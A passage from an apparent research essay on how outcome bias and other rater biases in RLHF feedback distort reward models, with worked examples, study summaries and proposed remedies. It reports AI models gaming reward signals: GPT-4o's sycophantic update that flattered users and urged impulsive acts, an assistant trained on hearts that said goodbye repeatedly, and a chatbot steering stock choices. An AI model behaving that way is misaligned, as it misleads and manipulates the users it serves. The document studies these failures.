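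Other outcome effects are systematic but harmless, because they apply equally to every response to a prompt. People who ask for help with a visa application fail more often than people who ask for a pancake recipe, and they may rate any response lower as a result. A reward model trained on ratings of single responses will learn to score visa advice lower. The assistant can't exploit this, because it doesn't choose the prompt.

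The mathematics of the training step makes this exact. Developers usually train an assistant to raise its scores while penalising it for moving too far from the model it started as. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the standard formula for the ideal result:

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π_base(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, and π(y | x) is the probability after training. The number β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding f(x) to the score of every response to the prompt multiplies both the numerator for each response and Z(x) by e^(β·f(x)), so the factor cancels.

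*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the DPO method, proves that adding such a constant changes neither the predicted comparisons nor the optimal assistant. Real training only approximates that optimum, so a constant might still affect how smoothly training runs. The result is also limited because the prompt includes the conversation so far. If the assistant's first reply discourages the user and every later reply gets a low rating, the low ratings look like a property of the later prompts. Training that treats each reply separately would then leave the discouraging reply uncorrected.

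Averaging can even make biased labels useful. A traveller who marks down good advice after one unlucky journey is making an error, but the share of thumbs-ups across thousands of travellers rises and falls with how often the advice works. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes in a series of similar cases are fair evidence, and the developer has such a series, which no single rater had. This is a strong argument against worrying about outcome bias in large datasets, as long as a higher success rate means better advice.

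### When one style reaches more capable users

That condition fails if different responses reach different people. Imagine an assistant that answers programming questions either tersely or step by step, depending on a setting that the reward model doesn't see. The two styles are equally good for everyone. Experts choose the terse style, and 80% of them get their programs to work. Novices choose the step-by-step style, and 50% of them succeed.

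| Style | Users | Good outcomes | Thumbs-up share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | Experts | 80% | 0.72 |
| Step by step | Novices | 50% | 0.60 |

The reward model learns to score terse answers higher, and training makes the assistant terse with everyone. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of the gap between terse and longer answers more precise. The outcomes behind this gap result from users' own choices, like those in the robot studies. Their effect doesn't average out because the style of a response predicts what kind of user received it.

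If the prompt reveals the user's expertise, the reward model could attribute the difference in labels to the prompt, where it would do no harm. But it can learn to do this only if some experts got step-by-step answers and some novices got terse ones. If every expert got a terse answer, the effects of expertise and terseness can't be separated using the labels, and the model may attribute part of the difference to each.

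Pairwise comparisons remove outcome bias when both responses share the outcome. If a novice whose program failed compares the same advice in both styles, disappointment lowers the novice's opinion of each version by the same amount. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two, so the disappointment cancels out. Novices would then split evenly between the styles, and so would experts.

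### Advice that changes what people attempt

Comparisons help much less when the responses themselves lead to different results. For example, an assistant that advises small-business owners might recommend either a bold plan with a 40% chance of a result worth 10, or a safe plan with a 90% chance of a result worth 2. Failure is worth nothing. The bold plan is worth more on average (4 versus 1.8), but only 56% of users give it a thumbs-up, compared with 76% for the safe plan.

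An assistant trained on these labels would learn to recommend the safe plan. Users would have to approve of the bold plan 20 percentage points more often than the safe one, after both successes and failures, to close the gap. Some users may be right to prefer safety because they have no savings, but the reward model would favour the safe plan for everybody else too, unless the prompt mentioned their savings.

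Outcome bias only partly explains the wrong ranking. An owner who knew the odds and marks the bold plan down after a failure is judging a good decision by its result. But a thumbs-up also records a success worth 10 the same as a success worth 2. If owners instead gave scores proportional to their gains, the bold plan would average 4 and the other 1.8, and a model fitted to those scores would rank the plans correctly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that fitting scores by least-squares regression recovers the average value even when there is hidden context.

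Comparisons lose the same information, as in Knox and colleagues' auction example. A rater might see one result of each plan, always pick the more valuable one, and choose at random if both plans failed. That rater would prefer the bold plan only 43% of the time, counting every case in which it succeeds and half of the 6% of cases in which both plans fail.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trace the problem to how preference learning combines labels. They prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks responses by *Borda count*, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives, which ignores how much better or worse it is. They tested the result on simulated options with average values between 0 and 1. Every option above 0.8 was a gamble worth either twice its average value or nothing, with equal probability, and all the gambles succeeded or failed together.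 The learned scores closely followed Borda count, which ranks a gamble worth 0.9 on average level with an option always worth 0.4.

If this were the only effect, the assistants that Liang and colleagues trained on hindsight labels might have become too cautious. Their measure of true utility is 0 when a customer leaves without buying and −1 when a customer buys an unsuitable product, so an assistant that talked everyone out of buying would average 0. Their Llama 2 assistant averaged 0.18, so it must still have led customers to some good purchases. But no purchase could be worth more than 1, so the store had no option like the bold plan, which offers a large prize but usually fails.

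### Comparing two responses after following one

Real users can rarely follow two pieces of advice and compare the results. More often a user would read two responses, follow one, and later say which was better, although only the one they followed has an outcome.

Suppose the two responses are equally good. A good outcome raises the log-odds that the user prefers the followed response by 0.5, and a bad outcome lowers them by 0.5. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and in the Bradley-Terry formula they equal the difference between the two scores.) The followed response then wins 62% of comparisons after a good outcome and 38% after a bad one. If 70% of outcomes are good, it wins overall with a probability of:

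0.7 × 0.62 + 0.3 × 0.38 = 0.55

A bias toward the response the user followed is harmless if chance decides which one that is, because every kind of response then benefits equally often. But people are likely to follow the response that sounds more confident or looks easier to carry out. If the followed response wins 55% of comparisons between equally good responses, and users follow the more confident one 80% of the time, the more confident one wins 53% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.45). The reward model then learns to favour confidence, even though confidence didn't improve the results.

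The direction of the effect depends on how often outcomes are good. On hard tasks where only 30% of outcomes are good, the same arithmetic gives 47% for the confident response, and the assistant would learn to sound less confident.

Which effect a reward model learns also depends on whether successes raise ratings at all, which the experiments with machines did not settle. If users lower their ratings after failures but don't raise them after successes, the response they followed wins only half the time after a good outcome. Even with 70% good outcomes, its overall share of wins falls from 55% to 46%. Training would then favour responses that people are less likely to act on.

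Liang and colleagues' labelling method avoids this asymmetry because their simulated customer had a result from each store before choosing between them. The results could still differ through luck, but neither store had an advantage or disadvantage merely because the customer had followed its advice.

### Who bothers to rate

The examples so far assume that every user gives a rating. In practice few do, and those with unusually good or bad results may be more likely to. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe this problem for signals such as copying a response. A copy appears in the data only if the user liked the response and also chose to act, so a satisfied user who copies nothing looks the same as a dissatisfied one. Users are also more likely to act on some responses than others. They often copy a good factual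 answer but rarely copy part of an open-ended conversation, however much they enjoyed it.

An outcome can affect both whether users leave a rating and which rating they give. In the example of the two business plans, suppose that owners who win the large prize leave a rating 10% of the time and other owners do so 2% of the time. As before, 80% of the ratings left after a success are thumbs-up, compared with 40% after a failure.

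| What the developer measures | Bold plan | Safe plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average value to the user | 4 | 1.8 |
| Thumbs-up share if everyone rates | 56% | 76% |
| Thumbs-up share among those who rate | 71% | 76% |
| Thumbs-ups as a share of all users | 3.7% | 1.5% |

The last row counts a missing rating as a zero, as the Meta reward model trained on "Love Reactions" does. This gives the bold plan more than twice the safe plan's score, while the other two ways of counting thumbs favour the safe plan. The plans and the owners' opinions are the same throughout. Counting missing ratings as zeros puts the better plan ahead here only because owners who win the large prize rate more often. If owners with dramatic failures rated more often instead, the bold plan would look worse among those who rated, and a developer with only the ratings could not tell the two situations apart.

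It is unclear how large this effect is among real users. Wang and colleagues simulated selective feedback using datasets with complete ratings, which shows how the problem works but not how common it is. Their paper proposes a correction that aims to recover what all users would have said. But if a bad result has changed what users would say, even a perfect correction would recover the changed opinion.

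### How optimisation enlarges a small tilt

Adding more raters does not shrink a bias that shifts their average preference, even if the shift is small. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an example for a bias other than outcome bias, in which stressful working conditions change what raters prefer. If a fifth of the labels come from raters whose preferences have shifted by 15 percentage points, a response that deserves to win 50% of comparisons wins 53%. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this is a score difference of about 0.12.

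Training then multiplies the difference. In the formula for the ideal assistant, a score advantage of d multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(β·d). If the starting model produces confident and cautious responses equally often, an advantage of 0.12 for confidence gives:

| Training pressure β | Confident responses after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 20 | 92% |

When β is 1, the assistant only reproduces the raters' slight preference. More optimization pressure exaggerates that preference, so the assistant can end up far more confident than its raters' choices suggest. These values of β are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their account as a hypothesis to be tested.

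Optimisation also enlarges differences in quality, which limits the harm from the outcome effect. If the cautious response is better by 0.5, the outcome effect reduces its lead to 0.38, and with β at 10 the assistant still favours it by about 45 to 1. A small outcome effect should therefore matter most where responses are otherwise close in quality. It is likely to influence confidence, tone and the ambition of a plan, because responses can differ in these and still be equally accurate.

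Work on other biases provides good evidence that small average differences in a reward model's scores predict how behaviour changes. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They took questions containing a user's mistake, generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Drawing more responses made the selected one more likely to agree with the user on prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher on average, and less likely on the others.

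*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that a trait can spread even if raters don't care about it. A label records which response won, but not why. If a trait tends to accompany better responses, the reward model may learn to favour the trait along with the quality. When the link between the two was weak, choosing the best of 16 responses instead of taking a single one raised the share with the trait from 11% to 33%. When the link was negligible, the share did not rise, as expected from the example of the trains. In another test, the effect appeared when just 5% of the training pairs had the trait only in the winning response. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link into their models, so the results show that training can spread a trait through such a link, but not how often such links arise.

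*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes a milder case in a product with real users. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, and users often left one when ending a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The developers then trained assistants with different weights on the reward model for hearts, alongside weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

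| Weight on hearts | Responses containing "bye" | Change in heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72% | (baseline) |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | +28% |

Both of the assistants trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. The mechanism is the same as in the example of the two programming styles, although no outcome bias was involved. People gave ratings in circumstances linked to a feature of the text, and training made that feature more common. The developers could measure the goodbyes by counting a single word, but a gradual shift towards safer business plans would be much harder to detect.

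## When raters see outcomes in current training

Raters can mark an assistant down for a bad result only if they know about it. Much of the feedback developers have publicly described is probably given before the result is known, but OpenAI and Meta have discussed moving to later signals. The table sorts common kinds of feedback by what the person giving it usually knows about the result.

| Feedback | What the person knows about the result | Role of the person's own choices |
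|---|---|---|
| An annotator compares two texts | Nothing, unless the task includes the ending | None, because nobody has acted |
| A user reacts during a chat | Usually nothing, sometimes a quick test | Small |
| A user returns after acting on advice | Often the whole result | Large |
| A user rates a coding agent's session | Whether the program runs or the tests pass | Moderate |
| A user keeps or undoes an edit | How the edit looks, and later whether it works | The label is itself a choice |

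### Annotators and the end of the story

Paid annotators may be swayed by a response's length or tone, but they usually compare responses that nobody has acted on, so there is no outcome to influence them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, for example, Meta trained its helpfulness reward model on annotators' comparisons, using prompts that covered general conversation, instructions and reasoning.

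That changes if a developer builds the task from real cases and includes their outcomes. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored trainees' diagnostic decisions in six short cases. Each case had two versions, which differed only in a final sentence giving a good or bad clinical outcome. The decisions averaged 6.26 out of 10 with a good outcome and 5.25 with a bad one, where 5 or below meant insufficient.

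The supervisors were experienced professionals judging work in their own field, so expertise doesn't seem to protect much against outcome bias. Most of their written feedback was about the trainee's process, so a developer who read only the comments might well have thought the supervisors were ignoring the outcome.

### Thumbs and hearts during a chat

In April 2025, users' ratings probably helped to make GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, more sycophantic. The change was noticeable after an update that OpenAI rolled out on the 24th and 25th. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on the 28th and explained the failure a few days later.

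OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training with several reward signals at once. The update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses. But it is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed to the problem, because the update also changed the model's use of memory and fresher data, and OpenAI presents its account as an early assessment.

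OpenAI does not disclose when users gave those ratings or what they knew at the time. A few had probably seen some kind of result. For example, a user can run a suggested command, get an error, and return within a minute to give the original answer a thumbs-down, which makes the label a hindsight rating.

The episode is stronger evidence against immediate ratings than for outcome bias. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead. Liang and colleagues recommend something similar based on their hindsight experiments. But long-term satisfaction would also reflect the results of users' own choices. If the sycophantic model encouraged a user to quit a job, the user might be delighted with the model three months later because a better job happened to turn up.

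According to Meta's account of training on hearts, the team built a dataset of a million responses from real conversations and over-represented the rare hearts so that they made up 10% of it. The examples don't record when a user left the heart, so the reward model couldn't distinguish a heart given on first reading from one given after the user had tried the advice.

Most hearts seem to have been of the first kind. In the examples the team read, users tended to heart encouraging messages and factual answers they perceived as correct, as well as goodbyes. The trained reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, which is roughly what one would expect if people press the heart before checking anything. However, the model was also fairly small and may have lacked the knowledge to tell them apart. The assistant given the larger weight on hearts lost 16% on Meta's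 helpfulness score, while the one given the smaller weight lost 4%.

### Users who come back

Meta chose hearts partly because they seemed to reflect longer-term satisfaction. The team checked whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A 10-percentage-point higher rate of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and come back. The correlation doesn't show that users give hearts to advice that works.

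A developer could also train on whether users come back. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* mentions next-day return as a possible signal and lists retention and trust among future objectives, but warns that very long-term signals can be hard to model. If return were the signal, outcomes could affect the labels without anyone filling in a rating. A user who loses money on a tip may never open the app again, but neither may a user who no longer needs it because the assistant solved their problem.

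Many people now have outcomes of this kind. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites an estimate by the personal finance company NerdWallet that over 200 million people a month use generative AI for help with money. Of the Americans who had followed its advice, a fifth did so immediately, without asking a follow-up question, and almost a third said their finances had suffered.

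Rahman and colleagues' experiment shows why such users may struggle to tell how much of the result was due to the AI. The 240 participants ranked three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with a chatbot, and ranked them again. The researchers had decided in advance which ranking the chatbot would argue for, regardless of what the participant thought. For half of the participants, the chatbot tied its arguments to personal details such as their occupation, income and values, but the recommendation and the evidence stayed the same.

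Of the participants who heard the personal arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. Those who heard them also moved further towards the chatbot's ranking, on average, and reported feeling more influenced. But Rahman and colleagues found no detectable difference between the groups in any of seven ratings of the chatbot, including its trustworthiness, its intelligence and whether it was right. The average rating for response quality was 5.86 out of 7 with the personal arguments and 5.92 without them.

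A reward model trained on those quality ratings would score the two styles almost equally, although one of them changed many more decisions. The stocks had no correct order, so the more influential chatbot was not giving worse advice. A study of this size could also have missed a small difference in ratings. All the ratings came straight after the chat, and nobody found out how the stocks performed.

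If the stocks had then fallen, an investor who had followed the chatbot's advice to switch could have seen the loss as the result of a free choice and not blamed the chatbot. Another investor might have blamed it for the whole loss. Neither rating would have measured the chatbot's actual influence, which Rahman and colleagues could see only by comparing randomly assigned groups.

### Coding sessions and edits

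A coding agent is a model that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Someone who rates its work at the end of a session can often see right away whether the program runs. This result depends more directly on the AI's work than the results of the robot missions did, because the agent wrote the code. But users' choices still affect the result. For example, two people may receive the same patch, and only one may test it before putting it into a live system.

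The visible result can also be a poor predictor of the one that matters. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, had agents write tests for known bugs in 158 tasks. A good test fails while the bug is present and passes once the bug is fixed. At the end of a session, before a fix exists, a programmer can check only that the test fails. Of 1,255 attempts, 722 produced a test that ran and failed as it should. Only 208 of those, or 29%, also passed the hidden checks, which used the real fix and an unrelated change to the code.

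A user who rates such a session when it ends has seen one outcome but not the next. Most users who were pleased to see their new test fail would have been pleased too early. This weakens the case for treating a visible result as hindsight, even in programming, where results arrive faster than almost anywhere else.

Accepting an edit is a different sort of label because it records what the user did with the suggestion, which is compliance in the terms of the robot studies. A user who accepts a suggested line within a second usually hasn't run it, so the acceptance resembles an immediate rating. If the developer instead counts edits that are still in the file a day later, the label also reflects whether the code worked, whether the user's plans changed, and whether a colleague rewrote the file.

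Even when programmers accept or reject a suggestion instantly, the outcome of the previous one could affect their choice. A programmer whose last accepted edit broke the build may reject the next one, however good it is. The second edit's label would then reflect blame for the first. This is an inference, but people in the 45-building robot mission did differ in whether they followed the robot's advice immediately after its first mistake. A developer training on acceptances could check whether rejections are more common after failed builds.

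### Biases that many raters share

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have proposed an audit for biases caused by a rater's condition at the time of rating. They focus on paid raters under strain, for example after hours of distressing material, who may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. Their framework does not cover what raters know about results, but its definition of a rater's state includes mood and attention, so an angry customer might still fit it.

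Nobody has tested the framework on real labels. Its most direct prediction is that raters' preference for validating responses grows with their exposure to such material, but testing this would require records that developers and their contractors keep private. The planned pilot would compare how three successive training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, respond to 200 prompts. It could show whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that it could not show what caused any difference between the stages.

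Their warning about evaluation applies to outcomes as well. Developers check a reward model against labels held back from its training. If those labels come from raters with the same bias, the model will appear accurate because it has learned the bias. OpenAI had a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o. It first tried the update on a small number of users, and measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update on the strength of the users' response and later said this was the wrong decision.

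Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also calculate how much information a dataset loses when raters share conditions. If N raters work in groups of n, and ratings within a group have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent opinions is effectively:

N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective sample size is about 48. The correlation is illustrative, because nobody has measured it among raters for RLHF.

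A single event can also affect many users' outcomes. When share prices fall, people who recently took investment advice tend to get bad results in the same week. Ten thousand ratings from that week could contain much less information than the same number of ratings of advice about unconnected train journeys, so luck would take longer to average out. The fall could also mislead a developer who compares one version of an assistant before it with another version after it.

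### Language models as judges

Many labels no longer come from people. Language models used as judges also annotate the data that trains new models, as *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) points out, so a judge's biases may pass into those models. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a growing reliance on judges to grade agents, because the records of agents' work are too numerous, long and complex for people to grade by hand. Some of these judges can run the code and inspect the files themselves, so they may see outcomes more often than human raters do.

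Researchers have tested judges for many biases, but seldom for outcome bias. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) examines six biases, including preferences for answers in certain positions and for well-known model names, but none concerns outcomes. There seems to be no published test that shows a judge an uninformative result and measures whether the judge's score changes.

The test-writing experiment comes closest. Yan and colleagues had a judge, the open model Qwen3-32B, score the quality of each agent's work on five scales, without asking it to predict anything. They then measured how well the scores separated attempts that passed the hidden checks from attempts that failed, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure (guessing gives 0.5). The judge reached 0.728 from the record of the agent's work alone, and 0.831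 when the researchers also gave it the visible result. Showing it the correct bug fix made no clear difference.

This is an outcome effect, but mostly a justified one. All 208 good tests were among the 722 that ran and failed on the buggy code, so the visible result ruled out the other 533 attempts. By those counts, ignoring the agent's work and repeating the visible result would give an AUC of about 0.75, slightly better than the judge achieved by reading.

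Yan and colleagues object that the score no longer measures the process. A developer who already knows the result wants a separate assessment of how the agent worked, but the score just restates the result. If a training reward already included the outcome, the same mistake would count it twice.

Language models do show hindsight effects in other tasks. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight psychology experiments on moral and legal judgement with models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports that the models showed much larger effects than people in the replication on hindsight and legal responsibility. Those models are now several generations old.

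Nakayashiki's own experiment tested 11 recent models using results that were due purely to chance. Each model read about an agent choosing between two tools, one with a clearly better record over hundreds of runs. The agent picked the better tool, and the run either succeeded or failed because of a temporary error. The model then wrote a lesson for next time. A fresh session of the same model read the lesson, the full record and the last result, and chose a tool.

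After a chance failure, the fresh sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time if they had the lesson from that failure, compared with 0.4% if they had an irrelevant note instead. Some of this may have been reasonable, because in half of the scenarios the record did not state that failures were independent, so a recent failure could have been a sign of a current fault. The lessons had a much smaller effect in the other half, where the record did state that failures were independent and switching tools was a clear error.

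When the agent had picked the worse tool and got lucky, the lesson had almost no effect on the next choice. If judges behave in the same way, chance would make them too harsh on good work that failed without making them noticeably kinder to bad work that succeeded. It is uncertain whether the findings about lessons apply to scores, though, because the models wrote lessons about failures under an instruction to give recovery procedures, which encourages a change of plan even when none is needed. A judge filling in a score has no such instruction. The effect also varied considerably by model, with chance clearly affecting the lessons of six of the 11. Nakayashiki could rule out a large effect for the other five, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

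A judge may be swayed without seeing the result. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, the researchers added a casual remark from someone who had only skimmed the record and thought the agent might not have finished the task. The remark reversed about one in ten of the judge's correct verdicts. This is confirmation bias, a tendency to find what one has been led to expect, but an annoyed message from a user whose own mistake caused a failure could plausibly have the same effect if it stayed in the record. Letting judges check for themselves did not solve the problem, and they often changed their verdicts more when they investigated further.

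## Ways to separate the outcome from the rating

The easiest remedy is to tell raters to ignore the result, but it probably won't achieve much. In Aiyer and colleagues' version of the heart case, even people who said outcomes should not count rated the decision higher when the patient lived. *Debiasing the Outcome Effect* (2002), an experiment on lawsuits against auditors, reports that a simple warning about outcome information was only weakly effective. The outcome effect fell significantly when stronger instructions stressed that judging by outcomes is an error, or that the evaluation was a serious matter. A developer could put wording like this in annotators' guidelines, but there is no room for it on a thumbs-down button.

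### Explaining the bias and asking for reasons

*Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (Lu, Miazek and Bocian, 2025) tested two other approaches on a related bias. People judge a wrongdoer's character more kindly when the wrongdoing benefits them. In the first study, nearly 700 participants typed out tongue twisters and were told they had made about twice as many mistakes as another player, who was fictitious. A "decider" then split a £1 penalty between the two. Participants rated an unfair decider who let them off lightly at 4.35 out of 7 for moral character, and a fair one who didn't at 3.88. Among participants who had first read an explanation of the bias and how to avoid it, the ratings were 4.06 and 4.32, not a significant difference.

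The explanation did not work in a later study, where participants read about people who cheated in exams, took bribes or broke software copyright. They were still kinder to those whose wrongdoing helped them. Holding participants accountable for their judgements made no reliable difference in any of four studies, even when they expected a recorded interview about their reasons. Lu and colleagues suggest that people who have to give reasons may just find reasons that support their first reaction.

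If the same is true of ratings of an AI, making annotators justify their labels would improve their arguments without reducing the bias. The results carry over only loosely, though, because the two deciders in the first study behaved differently, whereas outcome bias means judging identical behaviour differently when the results differ.

### Judging cases side by side

Most labels are already comparisons, and judging two cases together can increase outcome bias. In *Overcoming the outcome bias* (2016), Sezer, Zhang and colleagues had participants judge a person whose fair intentions led to a bad result, a person whose selfish intentions led to a good one, or both together. Those who judged both gave more weight to the results, although the researchers had expected them to give less. The same thing happened when people recommended how to divide funds between investment managers. In the last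 experiment, drawing attention to intentions before people learned the results reduced outcome bias among those judging both.

(One of the co-authors is Francesca Gino, and journals have retracted some of her other papers over their data. On Many Co-Authors, a site where her collaborators record who collected the data for joint papers, the other three authors state that she was not involved in collecting data for any of these experiments.)

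Kneer and Skoczeń got the opposite result in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*. In their main story, a farm owner houses fruit pickers near a river and spends money on new kitchens instead of flood barriers. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other a flood kills a worker and two children. The table shows how much the ending affected the blame and punishment people thought the owner deserved, in Cohen's d.

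| What participants saw or did | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Read one ending | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Read both endings side by side, with two owners | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Estimated the risk before learning the ending | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Read two possible endings, then learned which happened | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Learned that an expert put the risk at 5% | 0.38 | 0.63 |

(The experiment with two possible endings had its own comparison group, in which the effects were 0.94 and 1.22.)

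The two owners had made the same choice for the same reasons, so participants who read both stories could see that only the weather differed, and most blamed the owners equally. Sezer and colleagues' pairs differed in both intentions and results, and the results may have been easier to compare. Side-by-side judging can help when the feature that is easiest to compare is also the relevant one. *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias: Joint Versus Separate Evaluation* (Bohnet, Geen and Bazerman, 2016) found that evaluators who saw candidates together relied more on individual performance and less on gender stereotypes.

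A rater who compares two different responses, each with its own result, is in much the same position as Sezer and colleagues' participants. If the better advice happened to end badly, the comparison could increase outcome bias. It would be safer to have the rater compare the responses before seeing the results, if the rater sees them at all. Pairs like Kneer and Skoczeń's, with the same response and two different results, would be more useful for training raters than for training a reward model, since neither response is better.

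### Rating before and after the result

A developer could also collect an immediate rating and a hindsight rating from the same person and keep both. The difference between them has at least three parts:

hindsight rating − immediate rating = new evidence about the advice + outcome bias + drift

Drift covers whatever would have changed anyway, such as the user's mood or memory of the conversation. If a shopper rates a chatbot 5 out of 7, then lowers the rating to 2 after learning that the television it called 8K is not 8K, the drop can combine a fair response to a false statement with annoyance at a wasted purchase, as in Liang and colleagues' store.

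A third rating would help separate the shopper's reaction to the chatbot's error from their reaction to the bad purchase. The developer could first tell the shopper that the chatbot was wrong about the resolution of some television, without saying whether it was the one they bought, and ask for a rating. The shopper would then learn about their own purchase and rate again. Any further drop would be closer to pure outcome bias. To estimate how much ratings drift on their own, the developer could have another group rate twice without any news in between. Splitting the news into two steps works in a mock store, but real shoppers usually discover the false statement and the bad purchase together.

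Giving the first rating may also change the hindsight rating. A user who wants to appear consistent might repeat the first, as some of Baron and Hershey's participants did. That would reduce outcome bias in the second rating but also hide legitimate changes of mind.

The closest experimental evidence suggests the benefit is small. When Kneer and Skoczeń had people estimate the flood risk before learning the ending, the outcome's effect on blame fell only from 0.70 to 0.56. Across this story and a second one about a speeding driver, the reduction was not significant for blame (p = 0.34) but was for punishment. Those participants estimated a probability in advance and did not rate the owner, so an earlier rating might influence people's later judgments more.

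Averaging the immediate and hindsight ratings doesn't solve the problem, because the average keeps some of the error in each. The immediate rating can be too high because the assistant was too optimistic, and the hindsight rating can be too low because of bad luck. Comparing the two is more useful for finding conversations to inspect, since a large drop after a confident recommendation is a good reason to check whether what the assistant said was true.

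### Hiding the result

Hiding the result from raters prevents it from swaying them, but they must not have the option to look. In one version of Brownback and Kuhn's game, principals could choose whether to see the die before deciding on a punishment. Nearly 90% looked when it was free, and 30% looked even when it cost them 25 cents. Having the option not to look did not make them judge effort more carefully. Each number the agent bought reduced the punishment by only 7 cents in this version, compared with 57 cents when the experimenters hid the die from everyone.

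Hiding results only some of the time can also distort ratings. When agents decided whether to reveal the die, principals punished them 44 cents less for a revealed win than for a hidden one. Revealing a loss made no clear difference. Brownback and Kuhn suggest that principals took a hidden die as a sign of a loss. A rater who sees only some users' results might draw the same conclusion, so a developer should hide all of them or none.

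The result still needs to be hidden from outside raters, because uninvolved third parties were as biased as the principals. They were also nearly as curious, and 72% looked at the die when looking was free.

The drawback of blinding is that the rater may believe the false claim about the television, which is the problem that led Liang and colleagues to hindsight ratings. Giving the rater the manufacturer's specifications solves this, because the rater can then penalise the false claim equally whether the customer bought that television, bought another or went home. Where no such facts exist, a blinded rater has little to go on but the assistant's own account.

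### Showing several possible results

A rater could also see many results instead of none. Liang and colleagues' simulation produces one result for each piece of advice, but a developer could run it ten times. In the earlier example of the two business plans, a rater who saw one result of each preferred the bold plan only 43% of the time, although it was worth more on average. A rater who sees ten results of each and compares the totals prefers the bold plan 93% of the time.

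The simulation can vary how the user responds as well as chance events. Simulated customers would follow, ignore or misread the advice in roughly the same proportions as real customers. The label would then reflect what usually happens when people get this advice, rather than what happened to one careless customer. This label is close to the regret label for an adviser whose users only partly comply.

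Kneer and Skoczeń's results give some reason to think that people would respond well to this. Reading about two possible endings roughly halved the effect of the actual ending on blame and cut its effect on punishment by nearly two thirds. Stating the odds also helped, but over half of the participants still estimated the flood risk at more than 5% after an expert had given that figure. Where a developer knows the number, it would be easy to add a line telling raters that, for example, a plan works for 40% of the people who try it.

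Showing raters more simulated results reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct mistakes in the simulator. If the simulator overestimates the quality of one brand of television, all ten results will probably be too favorable to that brand. Raters may also focus on the most dramatic failure in the set, and nobody seems to have checked whether they weigh ten results sensibly.

### Adjusting the labels afterwards

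Developers who already have ratings influenced by users' results can try to correct the ratings statistically. They would record what each user did and what happened, and estimate how much a good result raises a rating. They could then compare responses among users who had the same results.

Comparing ratings only among users who had the same outcome removes the false advantage of terse answers in the earlier programming assistant example. Terse answers got more thumbs-ups overall (72% against 60%) only because the experts who chose them got better results. Both styles got a thumbs-up 80% of the time from users who succeeded and 40% of the time from those who failed.

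The same method gives the wrong answer when the response itself caused the result. Suppose two responses recommend different routes to the airport, and one gets 90% of travellers there on time while the other gets 50%. If travellers again give a thumbs-up after 80% of good results and 40% of bad ones, the responses get 76% and 60% overall. But both get 80% among travellers who arrived on time and 40% among those who were late. The adjusted comparison therefore shows no difference between the routes, because it removes the effect of arriving on time, which is what made one route much better.

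Adjusting for the result can even reverse the ranking of good and poor advice. In a hypothetical example, equal numbers of experts and novices receive each kind. Experts succeed 90% of the time with good advice and 70% with poor advice, while novices succeed 70% and 10% of the time. Experts also give a thumbs-up after 90% of their successes, compared with 70% for novices.

| Among users who succeeded | Good advice | Poor advice |
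|---|---|---|
| Share who are experts | 56% | 88% |
| Share who give a thumbs-up | 81% | 88% |

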